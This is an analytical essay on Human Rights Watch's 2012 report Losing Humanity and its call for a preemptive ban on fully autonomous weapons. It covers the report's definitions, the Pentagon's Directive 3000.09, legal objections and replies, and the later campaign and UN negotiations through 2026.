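# Losing Humanity: Human Rights Watch's 2012 Case for a Preemptive Ban on Killer Robots

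## What the 2012 report said and which weapons it meant

*Losing Humanity* (2012) is a 50-page report on "killer robots", weapons that could choose and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Human Rights Watch, a New York organisation that investigates human rights abuses, published it on 19 November 2012 with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who worked for both, was the lead author. Steve Goose, director of Human Rights Watch's Arms Division, edited it. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, reviewed its technical content. He also chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wanted such weapons banned.

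*Losing Humanity* argues that fully autonomous weapons could not obey international humanitarian law (the laws of war), would remove the restraint that compassion and the fear of casualties put on killing, and would leave nobody to punish for an unlawful attack. It therefore calls on states to ban these weapons before anyone builds one. Some experts thought they could be built within 20 to 30 years.

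Fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so there were no witnesses to their use. Docherty worked instead from published scholarship, interviews and military planning documents, relying heavily on the last. In its roadmap for 2011 to 2036, the US Department of Defense foresaw "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" in unmanned forces. It was already spending about $6 billion a year on these forces. A separate American roadmap for ground vehicles gave full autonomy as the ultimate goal. The Department also promised that humans would keep control of lethal decisions "for the foreseeable future". Docherty welcomed the promise but pointed out that a later government could drop it.

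Human Rights Watch and the Clinic asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty, to pass national laws to the same effect, and to review, from the first stages of development, any technology that could lead to such weapons. They also asked roboticists to write a professional code of conduct for research on autonomous weapons. The ban would cover only weapons, not autonomous robots in general.

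### The definition

The scope of the proposed ban depends on what counts as fully autonomous. Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three categories by the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, the machine can select targets and fire only on a human command, as with the armed drones of 2012. With a human *on the loop*, the machine selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine can do both without human input.

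*Losing Humanity* defines a "fully autonomous weapon" as any out-of-the-loop weapon, or any on-the-loop weapon with so little supervision that the human is effectively out of the loop. Without the second category, a state could evade the ban by seating someone in front of a screen. Docherty had evidence of this danger from Peter Singer, who writes on military robotics. He had described operators of an American defence system who had half a second to overrule it and seldom dared to. Their reluctance is an example of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong.

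The definition gives no threshold, though, such as a number of seconds or a limit on how many machines one person may watch. When the two organisations restated it in Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate* (2014), they described weapons that fire "without meaningful human involvement". This moved the quality of human involvement into the main clause but still didn't specify what counts as meaningful.

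Docherty also adopted Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous machines. An automatic robot, such as a robot arm painting a car in Sharkey's example, "carries out a pre-programmed sequence of operations or moves in a structured environment." An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open and unstructured surroundings and uses its sensors to adjust what it does. Human Rights Watch used this distinction to exclude a family of existing weapons from the autonomous category.

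### Four weapons against the definition

The best known of that family is the Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy first mounted on a ship in 1980 as a last defence against missiles. It fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, and the Navy advertised it as the only deployed weapon of its type able to autonomously search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets and assess the kill. Human Rights Watch classed it as an "automatic weapons defense system", along with its land version, the C-RAM, and Israel's Iron Dome.

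Sharkey's definition of an automatic machine doesn't describe the Phalanx well. The painting arm repeats its moves on a car that is always in the same place. The Phalanx tracks moving objects, calculates from their course and speed whether they threaten the ship, and aims accordingly, which is close to Sharkey's own description of an autonomous machine. It therefore counts as automatic only if its environment is "structured." In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) asked what a structured environment in warfare would be. Under Sharkey's definition, the same gun could be automatic in one location and autonomous in another, and Crootof concluded that a ban based on this definition would be unenforceable.

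Docherty had better reasons to worry less about these systems, which are stationary, defensive, and built to destroy munitions. These are reasons to think a weapon less dangerous, but they have no bearing on whether it is autonomous. They also hold only roughly, since Docherty noted that newer Phalanx models defend against helicopters and small gunboats, which usually have people in them. Singer was describing the C-RAM when he wrote about the half-second veto. If half a second is too little for real supervision, the C-RAM meets the report's definition under its rule about weak supervision, and is excluded only because it is labeled "automatic".

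South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry robot with a machine gun and a grenade launcher, raises a different difficulty. South Korea installed it for testing in 2010 along the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between North and South. Its heat and motion sensors can detect a person two miles away by day. Human Rights Watch classed it as a precursor because a soldier had to give the command to fire. But Docherty also quoted the journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which reported that the robot "does have an automatic mode, in which it can make the decision". The report defines an out-of-the-loop weapon as one *capable* of selecting targets and firing without human input. If the journal was right, the SGR-1 was such a weapon in 2010, whatever mode the soldiers used. Classing the sentry as merely automatic, on the grounds that a closed border strip is a structured environment,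 would put a machine that shoots people outside the ban, which the ban's advocates can hardly have wanted.

Israel's Harpy is the hardest of the four weapons to reconcile with the report. A cross between a drone and a cruise missile, it flies to a patrol area, searches for enemy radar signals, and dives onto a radar with an explosive warhead. Human Rights Watch also listed it among the precursors, which it described as weapons that "currently retain humans in or on the loop". A human decides whether to launch the Harpy and where to send it, but does not pick the radar it hits. None of the reasons for excusing the Phalanx apply, because the Harpy is mobile, offensive, and used over open country.

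The Harpy selects its own targets, even though a human has chosen the type of target, enemy radars. Crootof explains the difference by comparison with a robot vacuum cleaner. The owner can select a target by pointing the cleaner at a particular stain, or can set it loose in a room to find the dirt. Launching a Harpy is like setting the cleaner loose, because the human leaves it to find a particular radar.

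In 2012 the US military was still developing the last case, swarms of aircraft that one person would direct as a group. That person would nominally be on the loop, and the clause about weak supervision makes most sense for this kind of weapon. Crootof cites Singer's finding that operators performed, on average, half as well when they controlled two drones at once as when they controlled one. Nobody watching dozens could weigh each attack. The report's classification is consistent here, because a swarm that attacked under such nominal oversight would be fully autonomous, and none yet existed.

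### The Pentagon's directive

On 21 November 2012, two days after the report came out, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, the first public policy of any country on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". Unlike Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon expressly included systems that an operator supervises and can override, so the Phalanx is autonomous under the Directive but automatic in the report. Both positions still allowed such weapons. The Directive permitted supervised systems for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, provided they did not select humans as targets. Human Rights Watch wanted a total ban, so it could exempt them only by leaving them out of its definition.

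The Directive's central standard requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Within days, *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, objected that this standard was far from clear. It does not require a human to approve each attack. The "appropriate" level may vary by weapon, and the text leaves unclear who has failed to meet the standard.

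Human Rights Watch nevertheless saw the Directive as a partial success. Its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, published in April 2013, called the policy "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons. By default, the Directive limited unsupervised systems to non-lethal force against objects. The review also described the policy's exceptions and limits. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could approve a lethal system, once before development and again before fielding. In cases of "urgent military operational need," the deputy secretary could waive many of the testing requirements, but not the legal review. The policy applied only to the Defense Department, not the CIA, and would expire after ten years unless the Department renewed it.

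Mark Gubrud, a physicist and a member of Sharkey's committee, had read the same text the opposite way. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), he wrote that it looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of the call for a ban, since it presumed that the United States would develop and use such weapons under guidelines. *US killer robot policy*, published in September 2013, criticized the talk of a ten-year moratorium as a misperception. The critics had the better argument, because a moratorium stops everyone for a time, while the Directive told officials whose approval they needed to proceed.

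The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), citing advances in technology and changes in the Department and in the security environment. The official text carried in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023) states that the "core of the directive remains unchanged". The definition now has "an operator" instead of "a human operator". The old limits on the directive's scope remained, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) repeated the complaint about the CIA.

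A larger change to the Directive may be under way. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. This put the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, asked the defense secretary how the Department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no new text appears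 to have become public since.

### Whether such weapons already existed

Docherty wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". In 2012 and 2013, both supporters and opponents of a ban accepted this. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, military lawyers who opposed a ban, held that none had "even left the drawing board". Crootof thought both sides were wrong. She defined an autonomous weapon system as one capable of selecting and engaging targets independently, on the basis of "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". Her definition excludes a tripwire gun, which only reacts to a trigger, but includes the Phalanx and missiles that select targets by their general characteristics. Israel, Russia and South Korea reportedly had autonomous systems guarding borders and bases, and China and Russia had sea mines that determined when to release a torpedo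 and at which target.

Crootof classified weapons by what they can do. She treated human supervision as a matter of how their owners use them, and so of regulation. She added a rule about time that is close to Human Rights Watch's rule about weak supervision: a weapon is effectively autonomous if its operator doesn't have long enough to judge the target, its military importance and the likely incidental harm. She therefore counted the C-RAM and Iron Dome as autonomous even though a human must press the button. Much of her disagreement with Human Rights Watch comes from applying a similar principle to weapons that the report had set aside.

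A narrow definition can be worse than a broad one. Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent and grasp a situation as well as a human does. In 2011 it also said it had no intention of developing weapons that operate without human intervention. Crootof observed that a policy against autonomous weapons has little practical effect when the definition covers nothing that anyone could build.

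She conceded that critics could, "with some justification", call her boundary between machines that react and machines that draw conclusions arbitrary, and that there is ample space between the Phalanx and the Terminator. Human Rights Watch was mainly worried about weapons in that space, mobile machines that hunt people in places full of civilians with nobody effectively in charge. In 2012 it was fair to say that no army had fielded such machines. But the report's definition is broader, and the Harpy, at least, fits it.

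If such weapons are already in service, a ban would require states to scrap equipment they value, not just forgo weapons they might have later. Crootof expected states to refuse, and she argued that the lawful use of existing systems undercut the claim that the whole class was unlawful. Docherty had recognised part of this difficulty. She wrote that automatic defence systems "warrant further study" because human supervision of them might be ineffective and because even a successful interception over a town can shower civilians with shrapnel. The report left to others both that study and the question of which weapons a treaty should ban.

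## The argument that such weapons could not obey the laws of war, and the replies

Docherty's case for a ban has seven premises, stated in the numbered headings below. Several predict that machines will never be able to do certain things, and she makes these predictions more confidently in some places than in others. In her summary, she writes that robots with complete autonomy "would be incapable of meeting international humanitarian law standards". In the chapter supporting that claim, she writes more cautiously that "an initial evaluation" shows that such robots "would appear to be incapable" of abiding by the law's key principles.

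The difference matters because Docherty wanted to ban the weapons in every setting. Benjamin Wittes, editor of the national security blog Lawfare, objected in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* (2012) that if robots would protect civilians better than people do in even a few settings, a total ban would cause needless civilian deaths. Docherty could dismiss that possibility only with the certainty of her summary, which her chapter doesn't justify.

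### 1. Distinction requires reading people's intentions

Attackers must tell combatants from civilians. In recent wars many fighters have worn no uniform, so soldiers have had to identify them by their conduct. Docherty imagined two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human would understand that she is afraid and the children are playing, and would hold fire, but a machine might register "only a person running toward it and two armed individuals". Better sensors would not help, she argued, because the machine still could not relate to people.

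In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) replied that *Losing Humanity* had blurred two legal questions: whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, as biological weapons are, and whether a lawful weapon is used unlawfully, as when a soldier fires a rifle at a civilian. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city, so launching them at cities was unlawful. The missiles themselves were lawful, because Iraq could also fire them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an army could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert with a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, provided that something, such as a short range, keeps the machine there.

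This defeats the claim that every fully autonomous weapon would be illegal, but it does not answer Docherty's example of children with toy guns. Schmitt accepted that an anti-personnel weapon meant for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. He suggested that software could turn sensor readings into a probability that a target is lawful, which would fall if the target was a child and rise if the target carried a weapon. These two signs conflict in Docherty's example. The law also requires an attacker to hold back whenever a reasonable person in the same circumstances would hesitate, and Schmitt conceded that programming this standard would be "highly challenging".

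Her example shows that a machine must be able to hold fire, but not that it needs emotions to do so. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman treated her premise as a forecast about technology. They compared it to a bet that no machine will ever pass an "ethical Turing Test", in which an observer who sees only behaviour cannot tell the machine from a human. They allowed that the bet might succeed but saw no basis for such confidence in it. Humans also fail to distinguish civilian targets from military ones. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them, while the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

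Wittes asked about easier cases, such as an underwater weapon that hunts enemy submarines, or a robot that fires only on soldiers in enemy uniform. Tom Malinowski, then Human Rights Watch's Washington director, answered in a post that Wittes published as *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots* (2013). He wrote that a robot that fires on enemy uniforms might encounter children wearing jackets scavenged from dead soldiers. But he granted that one could conceive of fully autonomous robots using force lawfully, "even, in discrete cases, against people". He then defended the more modest claim that states could not write rules good enough to confine the robots to those cases.

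Lawyers still dispute the premise. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the critics misunderstand that principle and define the weapons too broadly.

### 2. Proportionality requires human judgment

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Docherty's example is an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. As cars come and go and then a school bus appears, the aircraft would have to keep revising its estimate of civilian harm and weigh it against the value of killing this leader at this point in the war. Nobody could program it for every such scene. Courts ask what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, and Docherty argued that no program could duplicate the psychological processes behind such a judgment.

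Schmitt separated estimating civilian harm from weighing it against military advantage, and considered the estimate the easier part because American forces already have a procedure for it that relies heavily on algorithms. The procedure accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. The estimate determines only how senior an officer must approve the strike. That officer then weighs the military advantage, which depends on circumstances. A strike that destroys a command post and kills five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is nearly beaten.

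Schmitt thought it unlikely that machines would soon assess military advantage well. He proposed that a human set a limit beforehand on the civilian harm acceptable in destroying, for example, one tank. The limit would have to be very conservative, and operators would have to be able to adjust it. The software might also raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks.

Anderson and Waxman expected responsible states to start with something cruder, such as a rule that the weapon may not fire if it detects any human within a set radius of the target. Such a rule would protect the school bus, but the aircraft would also often hold fire when a human commander could lawfully have attacked.

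Proportionality does take human judgment, as Docherty argues, but under either proposal a human can exercise it before launch by setting the limit. However, if the war turns while the weapon is out of contact, the limit reflects a military advantage that no longer exists, which is a reason to restrict how long and how far such a weapon may operate. Crootof's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality* (2015) likewise concluded that the crucial question was how best to regulate the weapons' use.

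### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had proposed a way to build both rules into a machine. His "ethical governor" is software that would check each attack before the weapon could fire. It would first run a series of yes-or-no tests and block any attack that broke a prohibition in the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Even a permitted attack could go ahead only if the machine's orders required it. The governor would then quantify the likely military success and civilian harm, and an algorithm would weigh them. The weapon could fire only if the harm was acceptable given the target's importance, and it would have to use the least harmful way of attacking.

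Docherty concluded that even with such mechanisms, robots would appear unable to obey the law. The governor's first step depends on knowing whether the target is a combatant, and the machine in the toy-gun example gets this wrong. Its second step treats proportionality as a calculation. She also considered "strong AI", machines that would match or exceed human intelligence. Experts disagreed about whether anyone could build it, but she argued that even if someone did, the machines would lack compassion and the ability to understand people.

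Arkin judged robots against ordinary soldiers. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth reported mistreating noncombatants and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot would feel no anger and would not need to shoot first to save itself. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, Anderson and Waxman wrote that it would be morally wrong not to seek whatever reductions in harm such technology might bring.

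Malinowski accepted that robots have these advantages but denied that they need full autonomy to have them. In *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems* (2012), he pointed out that a remotely controlled robot doesn't panic or tire either, and that it can approach a target just as closely. He saw no reason to give up "the added check of a human being exercising judgment" once the robot had identified the target and calculated the likely effects.

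Wittes answered that the check takes time. He imagined a small, quiet robot hovering near a terrorist leader whom humans had already selected, waiting for the split second when no relative stood within its tiny blast radius. He also suggested a missile that would abort in flight if it calculated a higher risk to civilians than its operators had accepted. The missile is a weaker example than the robot, because a ban on machines that choose whom to attack need not cover one that can only call an attack off. Malinowski conceded that the robot's strike might be legally proportionate, and asked instead whether people would be comfortable letting a computer weigh the value of a life.

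### 3. No one could fairly answer for an unlawful attack

Docherty considered four candidates for blame when a fully autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians. The commander didn't order that attack and may not have been able to foresee it. The programmer can't predict everything the machine will do. The manufacturer may have warned the buyer about malfunctions, and few victims of a distant war could sue it. Punishing the robot would achieve nothing, because it cannot suffer. She concluded that there was "no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility".

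Schmitt called this a false premise, since humans always program the machine and send it out. A programmer who sets it to commit war crimes is accountable for them. An operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by releasing a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from combatants into a place where the two mix. Commanders are also liable if they knew, or should have known, of such crimes and did nothing.

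In each of Schmitt's cases, somebody has done wrong. Human Rights Watch later considered cases in which everyone acts in good faith and the machine does something unexpected. Its *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) explains why the doctrine of command responsibility fits such cases badly. The doctrine holds superiors responsible for crimes they should have prevented or punished, but an officer might not foresee a robot's conduct and could not punish the robot. Civil law would not fill the gap either, because American defence contractors are generally immune from lawsuits over the design of weapons.

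Human Rights Watch's 38-page *Mind the Gap* (2015) extended this analysis. It found that "neither criminal law nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability" for the people involved, as quoted in JURIST's *HRW concerned over accountability for fully autonomous weapons* (2015). The result would be "no deterrence of future crimes, no retribution for victims", as quoted by Harvard Law School.

No individual is held responsible for some deaths in war, even now. The US Navy disciplined nobody after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and an honest mistake in combat is seldom a crime. Autonomy would probably widen this responsibility gap, because more fatal errors would start in software, with no single person careless enough to be convicted, and the same error could recur in every copy of the weapon. How much that matters depends partly on what else enforces the law. In *Human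 Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique* (2012), Anderson and Waxman called individual criminal liability important but "just one of many mechanisms". States, for instance, remain responsible for what their forces do with any weapon.

### 4. A machine could not judge military necessity

Docherty used the example of a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The intruder may be faking an injury, slightly hurt, or too badly wounded to pose a threat. The robot cannot distinguish these cases, so it might shoot again needlessly.

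Schmitt objected that military necessity underlies the whole of the law and is not a separate rule, so it adds nothing to the other tests. He may be right about the doctrine, but the sentry would still have to recognise whether the intruder was too badly wounded to fight, because the law separately forbids attacks on people in that condition.

### 5. The weapons might violate the Martens Clause

The Martens Clause protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. Docherty took her evidence of public conscience from a survey that Arkin had helped conduct. More than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life in war. Arkin had warned that the sample was too small to do more than describe the participants' views, and Docherty repeated the warning. She claimed only that the weapons "might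 contravene" the clause.

Schmitt argued that the clause operates only where treaties are silent, and that an extensive body of treaty law now governs weapons. But existing treaties barely address whether a machine may choose whom to kill, and Human Rights Watch asked for a specific rule partly because there was none. The organisation later published a 46-page study of the clause, *Heed the Call* (2018). Its *Reviewing the Record* (2019) presents that study with a much firmer conclusion, that the weapons do violate the clause.

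### 6. Machines would remove the check of compassion

Docherty granted that robots would not feel fear or rage, but they would also lack pity, which she considered one of the best safeguards against killing civilians. Schmitt called this "empirically suspect" and cited Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur as places where unchecked emotion had led to atrocities. Anderson, as quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, found the claims for human empathy "remarkably self-confident".

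The argument continued in 2025. In *The Fetishization of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defended comparing machines with real, fallible soldiers. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied the same year in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, where they argued that he was too optimistic about the technology.

Malinowski's version of the premise is better because it doesn't require soldiers to be kind on average. In *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems* (2012), he wrote that even the worst dictators must reckon with troops who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and that autonomous weapons would give dictators "an army that would never refuse an order". Anderson and Waxman replied that Syria's Bashar al-Assad needed no sophisticated robots to wipe out civilians. That is true, but Assad did need soldiers, and many of them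 deserted.

### 7. War would become easier to start

Leaders who risk no soldiers of their own may go to war more readily, and Docherty feared that civilians would then bear more of the burden. Anderson and Waxman answered that this reasoning holds soldiers and civilians hostage by denying them a more humane weapon in order to restrain their leaders. They added that it applies equally to existing weapons that strike from a distance. They are right, and an objection that also applies to cruise missiles and piloted drones cannot by itself justify banning only autonomous weapons.

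### What better technology would not answer

The objections about distinction, proportionality and the wounded intruder all depend on how well the machine performs, so they would not apply to a good enough machine. Wittes used this point against the ban, writing that it is already illegal to use a robot that can't follow the law, so the treaty would make a difference only to robots that can follow it.

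Malinowski replied that countries would be able to field effective autonomous weapons long before lawful ones, and his opponents agreed. Anderson and Waxman predicted that someone, "maybe in China, maybe in Russia", would sell a weapon that targets anyone firing in a city, without accounting for nearby civilians, adding that such systems "are much easier to create than lawful ones". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, takes a middle position. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that existing law already restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers", because users will probably not know whom or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

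Other premises hold even if the technology improves. Greater reliability would make unlawful killings rarer, but it would not make anyone accountable for those that remain. An army that never refuses an order also becomes more useful to a tyrant as it becomes more capable.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer advise campaigners to base their case on human dignity. They argue that a case based on the machines' inability to distinguish civilians from combatants may fail as the machines improve. On their view, an algorithm that selects a person for death reduces that person to an object, which is wrong however accurate the algorithm is.

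Human Rights Watch had made a similar argument in *Shaking the Foundations*, which said that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or the significance of its loss. It also considered policing, where officers may use lethal force only as a last resort and a robot could hardly persuade an armed man to surrender. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) examines autonomous weapons under six principles of human rights law and argues, as Common Dreams reported, that in some cases they may be incompatible with a principle.

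One difficulty for the dignity argument is that an artillery shell doesn't comprehend the value of life either, and its crew may never see the people it kills. Human Rights Watch answers that traditional weapons are tools in human hands. Schmitt would say the same of an autonomous weapon, since a human programs and launches it. The two sides disagree about whether deciding in advance to attack anyone of a certain description is enough human involvement in the death of a particular person. Better sensors will not resolve this, and Anderson and Waxman acknowledged that this part of their disagreement lay "close to first principles".

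The dignity argument would also justify only a narrower ban than Docherty proposed, because it gives no reason to prohibit machines that attack only missiles or radars. Malinowski told Wittes in 2012 that Human Rights Watch had never argued for banning systems that fire on unmanned objects such as incoming missiles. Wittes welcomed this but noted that the report recommended prohibiting "fully autonomous weapons" without making this exception.

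## The call for a ban in advance, the campaign and the UN talks

A preemptive ban prohibits a weapon before any army has fielded it. Docherty wanted a permanent one. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, proposed a temporary halt in May 2013. Human Rights Watch recounted a year later that he raised many objections to the weapons but asked only for national moratoria on producing, transferring, acquiring and using them while an independent panel studied the matter. Two other options are regulation, which would let states keep the weapons under conditions such as limits on where and for how long they may operate, and a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

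Human Rights Watch wanted to act early because it believed governments become harder to persuade as they invest in a weapon. A state that has paid for a weapon, trained troops on it and planned around it has a lot to lose from a treaty. The drawback of acting early was that in 2012 nobody could describe exactly what the treaty would forbid.

Campaigners had a precedent in the CCW itself. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol, which Human Rights Watch had campaigned for, against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering such a laser for sale and the United States had several in development, but none had become standard equipment. The protocol shows that states can agree to give up a weapon at that stage. But it covers only one narrow type of device, still allows rangefinders and other lasers that might blind someone by accident, and deprived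 armies of almost nothing they valued. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that armies want and that engineers can add to nearly any weapon.

### Objections to a ban as the remedy

Anderson and Waxman argued that a ban would fail even if it were desirable, because weapons will become autonomous in small steps. An air force might automate a drone's landing, then its evasion of missiles, then its return fire, and no single step would clearly make the drone a forbidden weapon. One answer is a treaty prohibiting any attack on people that no human has approved, whatever aircraft carries it out. Campaigners later moved toward this approach.

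Verification is a harder problem. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so an inspector would learn little by looking at them. In 2013, Gubrud and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep tamper-proof records of the human decision behind each attack, which inspectors could check afterwards. That might work between governments willing to open their records, but it would not catch a government that switched its weapons to autonomous mode in a crisis.

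Anderson and Waxman also expected the least scrupulous states to stay outside a treaty. They preferred that the United States and its allies develop their own standards and let these spread. The United States has since tried this with a non-binding declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than fifty states have endorsed. Human Rights Watch replies that a treaty stigmatises a weapon even for states that never sign. The 1997 landmine treaty partly supports this, since the United States never joined but almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines. But the stigma weakened when states felt threatened. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the treaty.

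Rosert and Sauer, who want binding rules, criticised the campaign for following the landmine model too closely. Unlike landmines, which were easy to recognise and had modest military value, autonomous weapons had no agreed definition, no victims to photograph and great military promise. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to ask for a duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a category of weapon, and to reconsider the forum for negotiations. The campaign has largely followed their advice on what to ask for, but most of its diplomacy has stayed in Geneva.

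### How the campaign began

The new campaign resembled the landmine campaign because some of the same people and organisations were behind both. Human Rights Watch had helped to found the landmine campaign, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, and Williams was among those who started the new one. Several non-governmental organisations met in New York on 19 October 2012 and agreed to form a coalition, a month before *Losing Humanity* came out. The coalition launched publicly in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator.

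The report did not give rise to the campaign. The same people were preparing both, and the idea was older than either. Sharkey's committee had existed since 2009, and in 2010 Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had urged the UN to convene experts on lethal robots. The report did not prompt Directive 3000.09 either, since the Pentagon had been drafting the directive long before the report appeared.

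Human Rights Watch later called *Losing Humanity* "the first major civil society report on the topic", which is fair. It gave the coalition a detailed case and a clear demand that diplomats could accept or reject. In November 2013, a year after publication, the CCW's 117 parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" the following May. That was quick for disarmament diplomacy. The report and the campaign together probably deserve much of the credit, and France deserves some for chairing the CCW that year and steering the mandate through.

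### Ten years of expert talks

The experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. The Group works by consensus, so any one state can stop it from adopting anything.

The Group's main early product was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Under the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and leave open how much control a human must have. At the next Review Conference, in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, were opposed. The parties gave the Group ten more days of meetings to consider proposals and work out "possible measures".

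Partly out of frustration with this result, states took the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it adopted a second by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, which led to two days of consultations in May 2025, open to every UN member. The United States voted for both resolutions but against a third in 2025. None of the three resolutions opened negotiations on a treaty. The votes showed that the resistance in Geneva came from a small minority of states, though it included some of the largest military powers.

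### From a ban to human control

Meanwhile campaigners changed their demand. In 2013 Article 36, a British group in the coalition, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", meaning that a human must understand and direct each use of force well enough to be accountable for it. The phrase shifts attention from the machine to its user. Campaigners could now ask whether the crew of a Phalanx gun knew what the gun would fire at, where and for how long, without having to settle whether it is automatic or autonomous.

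By 2019 the campaign was proposing a treaty that would create a general duty to maintain human control, ban weapons that could not be kept under such control or that target people, and regulate the rest. The Red Cross adopted a similar position in 2021. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that attack people, and for rules on the others' types of target, duration and area of use, and human supervision. This two-tier approach is narrower than the blanket prohibition in *Losing Humanity* and would leave missile defences legal.

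Support grew as the demand softened from a ban to a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch counted 30 states in favour of a ban in 2020. By November 2026 the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 130 in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The two totals are not directly comparable, because a state can support a binding instrument while wanting very little in it.

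The governments that favour two tiers disagree most about what belongs in the first one. France, Germany and several other European states proposed in 2022 to outlaw systems that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Few armies would want such a weapon, and it would be hard to use lawfully under existing rules. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would go much further and, as Edwards reported, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, "whether by design or in practice", and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Only Türk's proposal would clearly forbid the mobile, man-hunting machines that worried Docherty.

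### The text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW parties gave the Group a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. A year later more than 70 states were ready to do so.

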